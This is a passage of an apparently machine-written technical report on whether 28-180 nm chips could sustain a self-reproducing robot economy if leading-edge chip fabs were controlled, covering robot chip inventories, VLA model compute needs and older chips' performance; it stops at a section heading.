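# Could mature-node chips sustain a self-reproducing machine economy?

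## What is being asked, and the terms it needs

A self-reproducing machine economy is a set of robots, factories, mines and power plants that can build more of itself without human labour. Nobody has built one. Researchers study the idea because such an economy could grow much faster than one whose workers must first grow up and learn a trade, and because whoever ran it would need very little from anyone else. It would need steel, copper, motors, electricity and computer chips, and many people expect the chips to be the hardest part to make.

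How hard chips are to make depends on the kind of chip. The newest ones come from very few plants. According to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review, a survey of new technologies, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) controlled over 60 percent of the world's contract chipmaking in 2024 and made 90 percent of advanced chips. Those plants rely on extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print chip patterns with light of a very short wavelength and are sold only by the Dutch firm ASML. This looks like an obvious place to apply pressure for anyone who wants to slow or stop AI. The essayist Gwern Branwen made an early version of this case in *Slowing Moore's Law*. Branwen argued that emulating a brain takes enormous computing power, which depends on ever more advanced chip plants, and that because these plants are expensive and exposed to state action, regulating them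 globally could delay brain emulation.

Branwen's argument is about when powerful AI arrives, while the claim examined here is about a later time, when capable AI exists and someone wants to stop the machines it runs from multiplying. In its strongest form, the claim is that robots would go on building robots even if a government or alliance controlled every leading-edge chip plant on Earth and completely cut off the supply of new AI processors. The reasoning is that robots and factory equipment mostly run on older chips, which drive motors, switch power and read sensors. These chips can be made without EUV machines, and companies in the United States, Europe, Japan, China, Taiwan and elsewhere already make them.

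If mature-node chips could sustain a self-reproducing machine economy, much of the thinking about control focuses on the wrong chips. But the claim combines several questions, some of which have much better answers than others.

### Chips, nodes and fabs

A chip is a thin piece of silicon that carries transistors, which are tiny electrical switches, and the wiring that connects them. A large accelerator (a chip built to run neural networks) has tens of billions of transistors. A microcontroller, the small self-contained computer inside a washing machine or a motor drive, needs only a tiny fraction as many.

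Manufacturers build transistors directly on a disc of silicon called a wafer, one layer at a time. Lithography prints a pattern with light. Arena Magazine's *Teaching Sand to Think* describes how other machines then implant boron or phosphorus in the printed areas to set where current can flow, deposit wires and insulation a few atoms thick, and polish the surface flat for the next layer. Modern chips can have as many as a hundred layers, and a leading-edge chip takes thousands of steps. Finally, the manufacturer tests the wafer, cuts out the working chips and packages them for mounting on a circuit board. Older chips need fewer layers and steps, but the steps are of the same kind, and a plant that makes 1990s chips is still a very unusual and demanding factory.

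Chips are made in plants called fabs. According to the Stanford review, fabs can cost billions of dollars and take several years to build, and most chip companies specialise in either designing or making chips.

A process node is a named generation of this manufacturing, such as 180 nm, 28 nm or 5 nm. Smaller numbers mean denser and more efficient chips. The number once corresponded to a real dimension of the transistor but no longer does. A reader's comment at the magazine Works in Progress gives 57 nm as the distance from one transistor gate to the next on TSMC's 5 nm process. For the 3 nm generation, the industry's roadmap projected a distance of 48 nm. The number in the name therefore falls by 40 percent, while the spacing falls by about 16 percent. A reader's comment is a weak source for the exact figure, but it is uncontroversial that node names no longer match transistor dimensions.

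The gain in transistor density from a 28 nm process to a 3 nm process is several times smaller than the 87-fold increase you get by squaring the ratio of 28 to 3. An assessment that starts with the 87-fold figure will underestimate mature chips and reject them too quickly.

Mature node here means a logic process from 28 nm to 180 nm. The line is usually drawn at 28 nm, partly for engineering reasons. Down to 28 nm, chipmakers used flat transistors and could print nearly every layer in a single pass of deep-ultraviolet (DUV) light, the older, longer-wavelength kind used in chipmaking. Below 28 nm, they had to print some layers in two or more passes, and soon afterwards they had to switch to fin-shaped transistors. Wafers became more expensive, the savings per transistor shrank or vanished, and many products stayed on the processes they already used. US law has since reinforced the convention: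 the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 treats logic chips of the 28 nm generation or older as "legacy" chips.

Several nodes lie between the mature nodes and the leading edge, though the slogan "older chips need no EUV" tends to obscure them. Chipmakers also used DUV machines for the nodes called 20, 16, 14 and 10 nm, and for the first versions of 7 nm. If 28 nm chips were too weak for some job, the next thing to try would be a 14 nm chip, which is harder to make but still needs no EUV. Showing that 28 nm falls short therefore doesn't show that a machine economy needs the leading edge.

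### The machine economy and its closure

In Forethought's research note *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar suggest that a whole array of machines in a set of factories might replicate, with each machine making parts for machines that make parts for other machines. They think individual robots probably won't be able to copy themselves. A conveyor, a rolling mill and a lithography tool all belong to the array if the rest of it can't be rebuilt without them. The note estimates that the first doubling of such a robot stock would take very roughly a year.

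Closure is the share of parts, materials and know-how that a self-reproducing system supplies for itself. Anything it can't make and has to get from outside is an imported part, or "vitamin" in the field's jargon. A high closure figure can mislead. Suppose a robot weighs 60 kg, costs $30,000 to build, and contains 100 grams of chips worth $1,500 (these numbers are invented). If the machines make everything except the chips, closure is 99.8 percent by weight and 95 percent by cost, but they can't make any working robots once the supply of chips stops.

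Chip imports also have to grow as fast as the machine economy. If it doubles every year, it needs twice as many imported chips each year as the year before, and about a thousand times as many after ten years. A stockpile that looks enormous at first covers only the first few doublings.

Closure also has to include the means of production. An economy that makes its own chips in a fab it can't repair or replace will need imports once the fab wears out. Know-how is on the list because a fab depends on thousands of process settings that its engineers found by long trial and error, and these don't come with the machines.

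### Where the question came up

The most direct discussion of this question took place in the comments under a blog post. In *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder used US government tables of what each industry buys from every other to calculate how fast a fully automated economy could grow. With present production methods, Binder estimated, it would double in about a year. Binder has a doctorate in physics and works on biosecurity at the funder Coefficient Giving.

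One commenter had long assumed that doubling the output of cutting-edge chips would plausibly be the main bottleneck to doubling everything else, and that doubling it every year with current technology could be tricky. Overall, the commenter still thought chips were unlikely to prevent a fast industrial expansion, but wanted someone to analyse the bottleneck properly because many other people seemed to expect it to be decisive.

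Binder, who posts as djbinder, doubted it for two reasons: chips are too small a part of the physical capital the economy needs, even on pessimistic assumptions about their cost, and long lead times can be offset by building more of the sector. For example, if a fab takes three years to build and the economy doubles every year, fabs started today must serve an economy eight times as large. That is a heavy commitment, but the economy can make it early when the sector is small. In the fastest-growing economy that Binder computed, electronics of all kinds make up 6.4 percent of output and data centres 0.5 percent.

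He wrote, "I haven't investigated in detail," and acknowledged that a larger sector in his tables might conceal a chip bottleneck.

He was told that everything depends on whether money can buy a huge and rapid expansion of a very complex industry with long lead times. Perhaps chips don't limit growth at the first doubling but do at the fourth, when the industry has to be sixteen times its original size. This reply seems fair. When chips are a small share of spending, like the 5 percent of cost in the invented robot above, the economy can afford more of them, but that share is little guide to how fast anyone can deliver them.

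In the comment most relevant to this report, someone then asked whether the others were distinguishing leading-node chips from chips in general. The commenter suggested that scaling up EUV lithography quickly might be hard, but that scaling up production of chips at larger nodes should be very doable.

Binder's method can't settle that, because the tables count output in dollars and don't distinguish between chips for an AI accelerator and chips for motor controllers. The calculation also assumes an economy with no foreign trade, so it takes full closure as given. Binder runs his automated workers on current data-centre servers with eight GPUs each (GPUs are the most common kind of accelerator), and the processors in those servers come from leading-edge fabs, not mature ones.

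The commenter's suggestion has the opposite problem, because even if the world could expand 28 nm production quickly, those chips might not be able to do what Binder's servers do. Binder conceded in the same exchange that growth could suffer badly if computing cost a thousand times more than he assumed, but he expected any slowdown to be brief because the cost of running AI keeps falling. Some of that fall comes from better chips, and an economy confined to mature nodes would not get that part.

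Other writing on chip bottlenecks tends to cover only the leading edge. The forum essay *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing* is about whether the output of cutting-edge AI chip fabs would grow much faster over the next decade if AI did all digital white-collar work at ten times human speed. Its answer is that it may not. Even if that is correct, it does not bear on whether 28 nm chips could sustain a self-reproducing machine economy.

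### Five tests

"Older chips would be enough" can mean at least five things, and each needs its own evidence.

1. Control of machines. Can chips from mature nodes run the robots and the plant well enough to replace the people who now do the work? Spinning a motor at the right speed is one level of difficulty. Looking at a jammed conveyor through a camera and working out which part to pull is another, and needs far more computing.
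2. Planning and design. Something has to decide what to build next, find out why a furnace keeps failing, and redesign a part when a material runs short. The computing for this can sit in a building far from the robots, so size and weight hardly matter. Total computing power and electricity do.
3. Rebuilding the fab. Can the machines make the chips, and also the equipment, chemicals and spare parts that a mature-node fab uses up? This is the closure test, and it can fail even if every chip in the economy is an old and simple design.
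4. Growth. Older chips need more silicon and more electricity for the same work. How much longer does the economy take to double as a result?
5. The chokepoint. Suppose the machine economy can do without the leading edge. Is there some other step in the supply chain with so few suppliers that controlling it would stop everything downstream?

Showing that mature-node chips can control machines doesn't show that the machines could reproduce themselves, and the usual mistake is to assume that it does. Robots were welding car bodies in the 1980s and 1990s, before the 180 nm process entered production. So in a narrow sense, chips cruder than any that count as mature today passed the control test decades ago. But those car plants were nowhere near reproducing themselves. People designed the cars, laid out the lines, programmed each robot's path and repaired the robots when they broke, and people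 in other factories made the robots' chips.

A machine economy could also pass some of the later tests and fail others. One with good planners and a large stockpile of old chips would pass the control and planning tests but fail the fab test, since it would run well only until the chips ran out. One that could rebuild its own fab might need 25 years to double. That would count as self-reproduction, but an ordinary economy growing at 3 percent a year doubles in about 23 years, so there would be little reason to hurry about controlling the slower machine economy. One that grew fast on 28 nm chips might still have to get its first DUV lithography machines from one of the very few firms that sell them.

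If mature chips prove too weak for planning and design, control of the leading edge will matter more, but only somewhat more, because the accelerators that customers have already bought will keep working for years after the last shipment. How much more it matters depends on how many accelerators there are, how long they last and how fast the economy is meant to grow.

Anyone estimating the probability of the whole claim should keep the tests separate, because their probabilities multiply. Suppose someone is 80 percent confident that mature nodes pass the control test, and 80 percent confident that they pass each of the next three, given that they pass the earlier ones. That person should be only about 41 percent confident (0.8⁴) in a mature-node economy that controls its machines, plans for itself, rebuilds its fabs and grows fast enough to matter.

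## List the chips by the process each one needs

The control test starts with a part-by-part inventory of a machine's chips that records what each chip does, which process it usually comes from, and whether an older process would do. The easiest way to avoid missing any is to start at a motor and work inwards to the main computer, because motors account for a large share of the chips in a robot.

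### The chips around a motor

A typical robot motor has three sets of windings. A microcontroller calculates how much current each one should carry, but its output is far too weak to drive the motor. A chip called a gate driver converts the microcontroller's signals into pulses strong enough to operate the power transistors, which switch each winding between the two sides of the supply thousands of times a second. Current sensors measure the actual current, an encoder measures the angle of the shaft, and the microcontroller uses both readings to adjust its signals. The usual calculation is called field-oriented control, which Silicon Saxony, the chip industry association around Dresden, describes as a way to get steady torque and less noise.

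The same parts appear in *Humanoid robotics* (Belančić, 2025), a product presentation from the German chipmaker Infineon. It lists a humanoid's chips by function, covering motor control, battery monitoring, charging, sensing, radio and memory.

Each motor needs six power transistors, two for each of its three windings, plus one to three gate drivers, two or three current sensors and one or two encoders. An industrial arm with six joints therefore has 36 power transistors and about 60 to 90 motor chips in all, including one to six microcontrollers.

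A humanoid has many more joints. *FRoM-W1* (2026), a project on steering humanoids with language instructions, used a G1 from the Chinese firm Unitree with 29 joints in the body and seven in each hand. If each of the 43 joints has its own three-phase motor and microcontroller, the robot needs 258 power transistors and about 470 to 650 motor chips.

These totals fit the published estimates. The market analyst Xiao (2026) estimates in *How Many Chips Does It Take to Build a Humanoid Robot?* that a humanoid typically contains 1,000 to 2,000 chips, roughly ten times as many as a conventional industrial robot. The chips outside the motor drives regulate voltages, monitor battery cells, read other sensors, store data and carry messages between joints.

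A power converter, such as the box that turns a solar farm's direct current into alternating current, is electrically very similar to a motor drive. It has the same six switches (or several in parallel in place of each one), with gate drivers, current sensors and a microcontroller. A factory line contains many motor drives and also programmable logic controllers (PLCs), which are rugged computers that read switches and sensors, run a fixed program every few milliseconds, and turn valves and motors on or off.

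### Why most of these chips stay on old processes

Manufacturers seldom publish the nodes of these parts, and Belančić's list gives none, so an inventory can only list typical ranges. The reasons for these ranges are well understood and differ from part to part.

Power transistors are built differently from logic transistors because they have to block high voltages. Silicon breaks down when the voltage across it exceeds roughly 20 to 30 volts per micrometre, so a 600-volt switch needs at least 20 to 30 micrometres of silicon. A logic transistor on a 28 nm process works at about one volt. Most power transistors carry current vertically through the wafer, and how much they can carry depends on their area, so they don't have a logic node. Gate drivers have to survive high voltages and also contain some logic, so manufacturers usually build them on special processes between 130 and 350 nm.

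Power transistors improve mainly through better structures and different materials. Gallium nitride, for example, switches faster than silicon. In a test that Belančić presents, a 308-watt drive switching at 100 kHz reached 96 percent efficiency and its motor ran at 55°C, compared with 89 percent and 68°C at 20 kHz. These are the vendor's figures, from a single operating point. They suggest that a machine economy could still run motors without gallium nitride, but the motors would be warmer and battery life would be shorter.

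Encoders and current sensors measure continuous (analogue) signals. Two transistors of the same design always differ slightly, and this random difference shrinks only with the square root of their area. Halving the error therefore takes four times the area, whatever the process. Newer processes also run at lower voltages, which leaves less room between the signal and the noise. Encoder chips typically come from processes of 180 to 350 nm, some of which are older than the mature range.

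Microcontrollers are mostly digital and would benefit from smaller transistors, but they usually keep their program in flash memory on the same chip. Writing to flash takes around ten volts, and the insulation that traps the charge leaks if it is too thin. A chip with embedded flash therefore needs bulky high-voltage transistors and extra manufacturing steps. Conventional embedded flash is largely limited to processes of 28 nm and above, and manufacturers who go below that have to switch to another kind of memory.

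There is also little reason to use a more advanced process for a chip that controls one motor. A 180 MHz microcontroller of the kind Belančić lists has 9,000 clock cycles for each correction if it corrects the motor's current 20,000 times a second.

Image sensors have to collect light, and a pixel three micrometres wide catches nine times as much as one that is one micrometre wide. Because the random noise in a photon count grows with the square root of the count, the larger pixel's signal-to-noise ratio is three times higher. Smaller transistors around the pixel help only a little. Motion sensors contain a tiny silicon weight on springs, and a heavier weight gives a stronger signal. Both parts are already mass-produced, and Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, put world output at 7 billion cameras and 31 billion micromechanical sensors a year.

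Network chips and PLC processors fit this explanation least well, since both do mostly digital work. Some newer ones are made on processes of 16 nm or below, but the jobs they do predate those processes. The first PLCs went on sale around 1969, before the microprocessor existed. The German robot maker KUKA introduced a PC-based arm controller in 1996, when PC processors were made on processes of about 350 nm.

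### The AI computer is the exception

Present humanoids use small chips to drive their motors and one or two large chips to interpret their surroundings. In the robot described in *Development of a Humanoid Robot Prototype for Multimodal Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), microcontrollers handle low-level motor control, and a single NVIDIA Jetson AGX Xavier module handles perception and planning. Jetson is NVIDIA's line of small computers for robots, and the Xavier generation uses a 12 nm process.

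Its successor is Jetson Orin. NVIDIA's presentation *NVIDIA Orin System-on-Chip* (Ditty, 2022) gives the process as Samsung 8 nm and the peak speed as 275 trillion 8-bit operations a second. *FRoM-W1* ran its control policy on the G1's built-in computer, a smaller Orin module called the Orin NX. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) took a G1 apart and found another large processor, a Rockchip RK3588, on the main board. CNX Software's *Rockchip RK3588 datasheet available, SBC’s coming soon* lists that chip as 8 nm too. Unitree's larger H1 carried an Orin NX and an Intel i7-1355U, a laptop processor made on a 10 nm-class process.

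None of these computers counts as mature-node, but none of them needs EUV lithography either. Samsung's 8 nm process is a refinement of its 10 nm process, and both print every layer with DUV light. The processes used to make the Intel chip and the Xavier do the same. Some robots already on sale therefore run their AI on chips made without EUV.

The assumption works better for the newest machines. Orin's successor, Jetson Thor, performs up to 2,070 trillion 4-bit operations a second, with 128 GB of memory and a power limit of 130 watts (Maheshwari 2025, *Introducing NVIDIA Jetson Thor, the Ultimate Platform for Physical AI*). According to a comparison by the electric-vehicle site Electrek, Thor is made on TSMC's 4N process, which uses EUV. Boston Dynamics will use Thor in its Atlas humanoid (Crouse, *Nvidia's Jetson AGX Thor 'Robot Brain' Is Now Available*). NVIDIA also names FANUC, one of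 the largest makers of industrial arms, among the companies building on Thor, so an inventory of arms that leaves out the AI computer may be out of date fairly soon.

Tesla designs its own chips. The same comparison lists its AI4 computer, in production since 2023, under Samsung's 7 nm process, which uses EUV for some layers. The comparison relies partly on a teardown, and some of its entries are uncertain. Samsung will make the next chip, AI5, on a 2 nm process, a choice that Electrek (2026) called a surprise.

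AI computers for robots have also used 28 nm chips. NVIDIA's first Jetson board, from 2014, had a 28 nm chip with 192 graphics cores, compared with 2,048 in the full Orin. Rockchip and others still sell 28 nm processors that can run small neural networks. Whether these chips are fast enough depends on how much computing the robot's control takes.

### Memory has its own scale

An AI computer needs memory, and memory nodes don't correspond to logic nodes. DRAM, the working memory, stores each bit as charge on a capacitor, with one transistor to access it. As the cells shrank, manufacturers had to build taller, thinner capacitors to hold enough charge to read. They name DRAM generations after the spacing of lines in the cell array, and since about 2016 they have used labels such as 1x, 1y, 1z, 1a, 1b and 1c, which run from just under 20 nm to a little over 10 nm. A fab set up to make 16 nm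 DRAM can't simply switch to 16 nm processors, or vice versa.

DRAM makers adopted EUV late and at different times. Samsung introduced it in the 1z generation and used it for more layers in 1a. SK hynix started using it in 1a, in 2021. Micron used only DUV through 1b and adopted EUV in the next generation, in 2025. Micron made LPDDR5X, the type of memory in Thor, in its DUV-only generations, so even the newest robot computers don't depend on EUV for their memory.

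Older DRAM is still on sale. Winbond in Taiwan, for instance, has long sold small chips made on processes of about 25 to 46 nm. A common size is 4 gigabits, or half a gigabyte, so matching the 16 GB in a G1's Orin NX would take 32 of them. That many chips would be awkward to house in a robot's chest and would use more power, but they would fit on a circuit board.

Around 2013, manufacturers of storage flash began stacking the cells vertically instead of shrinking them further. Current chips have hundreds of layers, but the features in each are fairly coarse, so they don't need EUV. The difficult step is etching very deep, narrow holes through the whole stack, which takes specialised tools that an ordinary mature-node logic fab doesn't have. Older flat flash chips are still available in small capacities.

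### The inventory

The motor-part counts in this table come from the arithmetic above, for a six-joint arm, a 43-joint humanoid and a basic three-phase converter. The other counts and the node ranges are rough estimates.

| Part | Count: arm / humanoid / converter | Usual node | 28 to 180 nm version on sale? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor or converter microcontroller | 1–6 / 43 / 1 | 28–180 nm | Yes |
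| Gate driver | 6–18 / 43–129 / 1–3 | 130–350 nm | Yes |
| Power transistor | 36 / 258 / 6 | No logic node | Needs no logic node; widely sold |
| Current sensor | 12–18 / 86–129 / 2–3 | 130–350 nm | Yes |
| Position encoder | 6–12 / 43–86 / 0 | 180–350 nm | Yes |
| Image sensor | 0–2 / 2–6 / 0 | 65–110 nm for the pixels | Yes |
| Motion sensor | 0–1 / 1–3 / 0 | 110–180 nm for the readout | Yes |
| Network chip | 7–15 / 40–90 / 1–2 | 28–180 nm | Yes |
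| PLC or path-planning processor | 1–2 / 0 / 0; at least 1 per factory line | 10–45 nm | Yes, slower |
| AI computer | 0–1 / 1–2 / 0 | 2–12 nm | Only much weaker ones |
| DRAM | 1–8 / 4–16 / 0 | 10–20 nm on the DRAM scale | Small chips, about 25–46 nm on that scale |
| Storage flash | 1–2 / 2–4 / 0 | Stacked cells | Small flat chips only |

### How the list can mislead

Almost all of a humanoid's chips appear to be mature, but the few newer processors provide most of its computing power. If a humanoid contains 1,500 chips, and only two processors and a dozen memory chips come from newer processes, then 99 percent of its chips are mature. Suppose all 43 joint microcontrollers run at 180 MHz and perform four operations per clock tick. Together they perform about 31 billion operations a second. NVIDIA rates the 16 GB Orin NX at 100 trillion, more than 3,000 times as many. Peak ratings overstate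 the Orin's performance, and its operations are simpler, but these differences are far too small to explain the gap.

Estimates of a robot's chip costs can leave out the large processors for machine learning. Infineon's estimate of $500 of chips per humanoid, reported by All About Industries, excludes them. Xiao's figures cover the whole robot. She puts chips at about 10 percent of a humanoid's parts cost in 2025 and expects 21.3 percent by 2031, partly because of AI accelerators. For industrial arms, she expects the share to stay near 8 percent.

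A manufacturer may also choose a more advanced node than the job requires. Tom's Hardware's *Tesla's AI5 with 2nm-class node tapes out at Samsung Foundry* reports that both Samsung and TSMC will make Tesla's AI5 chip for cars, robots and data centres. A company that wants one chip for all three has reasons unrelated to robots for choosing an advanced process. Research robots are also weak evidence of what the job requires. In *Perceptive Humanoid Motion from Simulation* (2026), the G1's Orin NX still ran the control loop, while a Mac mini on the robot's back generated its movements. The Mac's processor is made on a 3 nm process, but we can infer very little from a ready-made desktop computer about the oldest chip that would have worked.

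The oldest chip that has done the same job is a better guide to the process needed. KUKA's 1996 controller is only a partial guide, because a person still had to program the arm's path, as with the welding robots of that time.

Finally, the list has to include the chips inside the factory's own tools. A humanoid's parts list leaves out the controllers in the machines that wound its motors and ground its gears. In a chip fab, the wafer-handling robots, vacuum pumps, lithography machines and inspection microscopes all have controllers and computers. If any of these tools needs a leading-edge chip, the economy depends on leading-edge chips even if none of its products contain one.

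The first 28 nm fabs are fairly strong evidence that a 28 nm fab can work without chips newer than about 32 nm. Chipmakers began producing 28 nm chips in 2010, when the densest processors on the market came from 32 nm processes. The tools in those fabs, and the computers that engineers used to design the chips, must have run on chips of about 32 nm or older. But tool makers have since redesigned many of their machines around newer processors, so a machine economy would need the old designs or have to adapt the new ones. The fabs of 2010 also had thousands of engineers and technicians, whose work the tool computers did not have to do.

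## Compare the computing robots need with what older processes deliver

A robot's control software runs in layers. The fastest layer makes thousands of simple corrections a second, while the slowest analyzes the scene a few times a second and does far more arithmetic each time. Mature chips handle the fast layers easily, so whether they can control a robot depends on whether they can run the slow ones.

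### What each layer needs

The fastest layer corrects the current in each motor. Each correction takes a few hundred operations (an operation is one addition or multiplication), so a motor corrected 20,000 times a second needs about 10 million operations a second. The microcontroller in each joint can easily handle this.

To keep the robot balanced, its computer has to work out how hard every joint should push. The conventional method solves the equations of motion for the whole body, typically 500 to 1,000 times a second. Each solution for a humanoid takes very roughly 2 million operations, or one or two billion a second in total. Simpler methods need fewer. Honda showed its ASIMO humanoid walking in 2000, when 180 nm was the newest logic process in volume production, so walking on prepared floors doesn't require a newer process.

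Many newer robots instead use a small neural network to control walking. A neural network multiplies its inputs by stored numbers, called parameters or weights, that training has adjusted. A typical walking network has a few hundred thousand parameters and runs 50 times a second. Each parameter requires one multiplication and one addition per run, so a network with 300,000 parameters needs 30 million operations a second, about as much as three motor loops. Some companies use larger networks; Figure, an American humanoid maker, says its Helix 02 system runs one with 10 million parameters 1,000 times a second to control the whole body. That is 20 billion operations a second, which is too much for a microcontroller but very little for a chip designed to run neural networks.

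Recognising objects takes more computing. Image networks reuse the same parameters across the picture, so they need far more operations than they have parameters. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier from 2015, has about 25 million parameters but needs about 8 billion operations for one small picture. Running it on one camera's output at 30 pictures a second takes about 240 billion operations a second.

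The top layer in many current robots is a vision-language-action (VLA) model, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. It splits each image into patches and the instruction into pieces of words, both called tokens. As a rule of thumb, one pass through the network takes two operations per parameter per token.

π0 is a VLA model from the San Francisco company Physical Intelligence. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (Jiang, Clemons et al., 2026) describes a version that receives 256 tokens from each of three cameras and a 32-token instruction, for a total of 800. The language part of π0 has 2 billion parameters, each of which uses two operations per token, so one pass takes 3.2 trillion operations. The vision and action parts bring the total to about 4.1 trillion.

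| Layer | Runs per second | Operations per run | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current in one motor | 20,000 | 500 | 10 million |
| Whole-body balance from equations | 500 | 2 million | 1 billion |
| Small walking network | 50 | 0.6 million | 30 million |
| Object recognition, one camera | 30 | 8 billion | 240 billion |
| VLA model the size of π0 | 2 | 4.1 trillion | 8 trillion |

The first four rows are rough estimates, but a severalfold error in any of them would not matter much, because the VLA model needs about 30 times as many operations per second as all the others together, even if it runs only twice a second.

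### How often the robot must look again

Two runs a second is slower than the ten that Jiang and colleagues treat as acceptable. They reason that ordinary cameras deliver 24 to 60 pictures a second and ten is not too far below that. The *RhinoVLA Technical Report* (2026) calls ten a second the minimum for real-time control. Neither figure comes from a test of how slowly a robot can replan before it starts to fail.

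Robots in use get by with less computing. A VLA model usually plans a "chunk" of several movements at once, and the robot carries them out before it needs another plan. π0 plans 50 movements at a time. Its developers had it replan every 0.8 seconds on their slower arms and every 0.5 seconds on the others, so the robots carried out only part of each chunk before getting a new one.

Long chunks make a robot slower to react to changes. If a part slips out of the gripper just after the camera takes its picture, then until the next plan is ready, the robot carries on as though it still held the part. This delay matters little for a bolt in a fixed bracket but a great deal for a swinging cable.

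The ten-a-second standard also rules out some current hardware. The *RhinoVLA Technical Report* estimates that running π0.5, the successor to π0, five times a second approaches or exceeds the limit of an NVIDIA Jetson Orin. That estimate assumes 16-bit arithmetic at 40 percent of the chip's peak speed, and better software could improve on it. If the Orin, an 8 nm robot computer, misses the standard with a popular model, then a 28 nm chip's failure to meet it is weak evidence that the chip is useless. The worked example below uses both the ten-a-second standard and the slower one of one run every 0.5 to 0.8 seconds.

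### Parameter counts and the memory limit

The VLA models of 2025 and 2026 differ widely in size. *VLA-HWBench* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) timed 18 of them on two small computers of the kind a robot can carry. The smallest was Hugging Face's SmolVLA, with 0.45 billion parameters. NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 has 3.14 billion, π0.5 has 4.14 billion, and the largest tested has just under 8 billion. The first version of Figure's Helix used two networks, one with 7 billion parameters that ran seven to nine times a second and one with 80 million that ran 200 times a second. Google DeepMind has not published the size of Gemini Robotics On-Device, its model for robots without a network connection, so the rule of thumb can't be applied to it.

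A model's size is a poor guide to its speed. Xu and colleagues found that parameter count explained at most 15 percent of the variation in how long models took to run. GR00T N1.7 and VLA-0 are close in size, but VLA-0 was 53 times slower on the same computer. VLA-0 generates its movements as 208 tokens, one after another, and each token requires a pass through the whole network. GR00T and the π models start with random numbers and refine them into a whole chunk of movements together in a few steps.

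The computing a model needs also depends on how many tokens it processes. The language part of GR00T N1.7 processes only 156, so it needs less than 1 trillion operations per pass. That is under a third of what π0's language part needs, although GR00T is the larger model.

Memory bandwidth, the amount of data a processor can fetch from memory each second, limits the refinement steps far more than arithmetic does. The processor has to fetch each weight before it can multiply by it. When 800 tokens pass through the network together, it fetches each weight once and uses it 800 times. A refinement step involves only the 10 to 50 tokens that represent the movements, so the processor finishes the arithmetic quickly and then waits for the next weights. It also has to fetch the same weights again at every step, because they are far too large to keep on the chip.

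Processors running robot models often spend much of their time waiting for memory. According to *rMuscle* (2026), one set of layers in π0.5 running on a Jetson Thor needs a theoretical minimum of 1.1 microseconds for the arithmetic in each refinement step and 29.6 microseconds to fetch the weights. In *Characterizing VLA Models*, Vishwanathan, Subramanian and Raghunathan (2026) found that memory-limited action generation took up to 75 percent of the total time for a 7-billion-parameter model on Jetson computers. *Beyond LLM Serving* (2026) reports that even on an RTX 4090, a desktop graphics card with almost four times Thor's memory bandwidth, memory was the limit for 58 percent of processor time with π0.5 and 62 percent with GR00T N1.6.

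This limit makes older processes look better than they would on transistor counts alone. A 28 nm chip has far fewer multipliers than a current chip of the same size, but many of the current chip's multipliers sit idle during the refinement steps. Bandwidth depends mostly on the memory chips and on how many wires connect them to the processor.

Better software can also make up for older hardware. On a Jetson Thor, Xu and colleagues cut the time for one run of π0.5 from 318 to 44 milliseconds by using more efficient code and storing weights in 4 bits instead of 16 or 32.

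### What smaller models lose

The easiest way to fit a robot's control onto an old chip is to choose a small model that still does the job. The usual test is LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks such as putting a bowl in a drawer. The SmolVLA paper reports results for three sizes of its model on 40 of these tasks, with ten trials of each task. The model succeeded about 83 percent of the time with 0.24 billion parameters, 87 percent with 0.45 billion, and 89 percent with 2.25 billion.

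The loss was larger on the ten longest tasks, where success rates were 63, 71 and 77 percent. Each rate comes from only 100 trials, so the gap between 71 and 77 could easily be due to chance, though the gap between 63 and 77 is probably real.

SmolVLA's developers also compared it with π0 on a real arm that had to pick up, stack and sort objects. SmolVLA averaged 78 percent and π0 62 percent, although π0 has several times as many parameters. This suggests that a small model can do simple, well-practised jobs about as well as a larger one. It isn't good evidence that SmolVLA is better, because the developers were well placed to tune their own model.

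Harder jobs may need larger models. The 18 models that Xu and colleagues timed range from 0.45 billion to almost 8 billion parameters, and all had strong published results on LIBERO, so the test does little to separate them. Developers also train their models on demonstrations of the same tasks, so the scores partly reflect familiarity. In LIBERO-Plus, a 2025 version of the test, modest changes to conditions such as the camera angle and the robot's starting position cut success from 95 percent to below 30 percent. Jiang and colleagues note that larger models tend to be more accurate, but LIBERO scores don't show how large a model has to be to cope with an unfamiliar machine.

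Small losses also add up over a long job. If a repair has 20 steps and the robot gets each one right 99 percent of the time, it completes 82 percent of repairs without a mistake. At 97 percent per step, it completes only 54 percent. The robot can retry some steps, but not after a mistake like shearing off a bolt.

### What older chips have delivered

The best evidence that mature-node chips can run AI comes from the first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), a 28 nm accelerator that Google used in its data centres from 2015. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) describes the chip. It has 65,536 units that each do an 8-bit multiplication and an addition, and it runs at 700 MHz, for a peak of 92 trillion operations a second. Its memory bandwidth is 34 GB/s. Its rated power is 75 watts, though Google measured about 40 watts when the chip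 was busy.

Graphics processors also show what the older processes can do. All the figures below are peaks. The figures for the graphics processors and the Pentium are for 32-bit arithmetic, which takes much more silicon per operation than the TPU's 8-bit arithmetic.

| Chip | Process and year | Operations per second | Memory bandwidth | Rated power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First TPU | 28 nm, 2015 | 92 trillion (8-bit) | 34 GB/s | 75 W |
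| AMD Fury X | 28 nm, 2015 | 8.6 trillion | 512 GB/s | 275 W |
| NVIDIA GTX 580 | 40 nm, 2010 | 1.6 trillion | 192 GB/s | 244 W |
| NVIDIA GTX 280 | 65 nm, 2008 | 0.9 trillion | 142 GB/s | 236 W |
| Intel Pentium 4 | 180 nm, 2000 | 0.006 trillion | 3.2 GB/s | 55 W |

Some older chips had surprisingly high memory bandwidth. The Fury X, a 28 nm graphics card from 2015, had almost twice the 273 GB/s of a Jetson Thor, and a 65 nm card from 2008 had half the Thor's bandwidth. The TPU's bandwidth was low because Google chose ordinary server memory. The graphics cards drew more power to reach their bandwidth, and the Fury X also needed stacked memory chips mounted right next to the processor, which requires a separate packaging plant.

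These cards use too much power for most mobile robots, but some chips made on older processes use little. Eyeriss, a 65 nm research chip that MIT presented in 2016, ran an image-recognition network on 35 pictures a second using about 0.3 watts. The network was small by current standards, but it would be enough to find parts on a conveyor.

### One model on the first TPU

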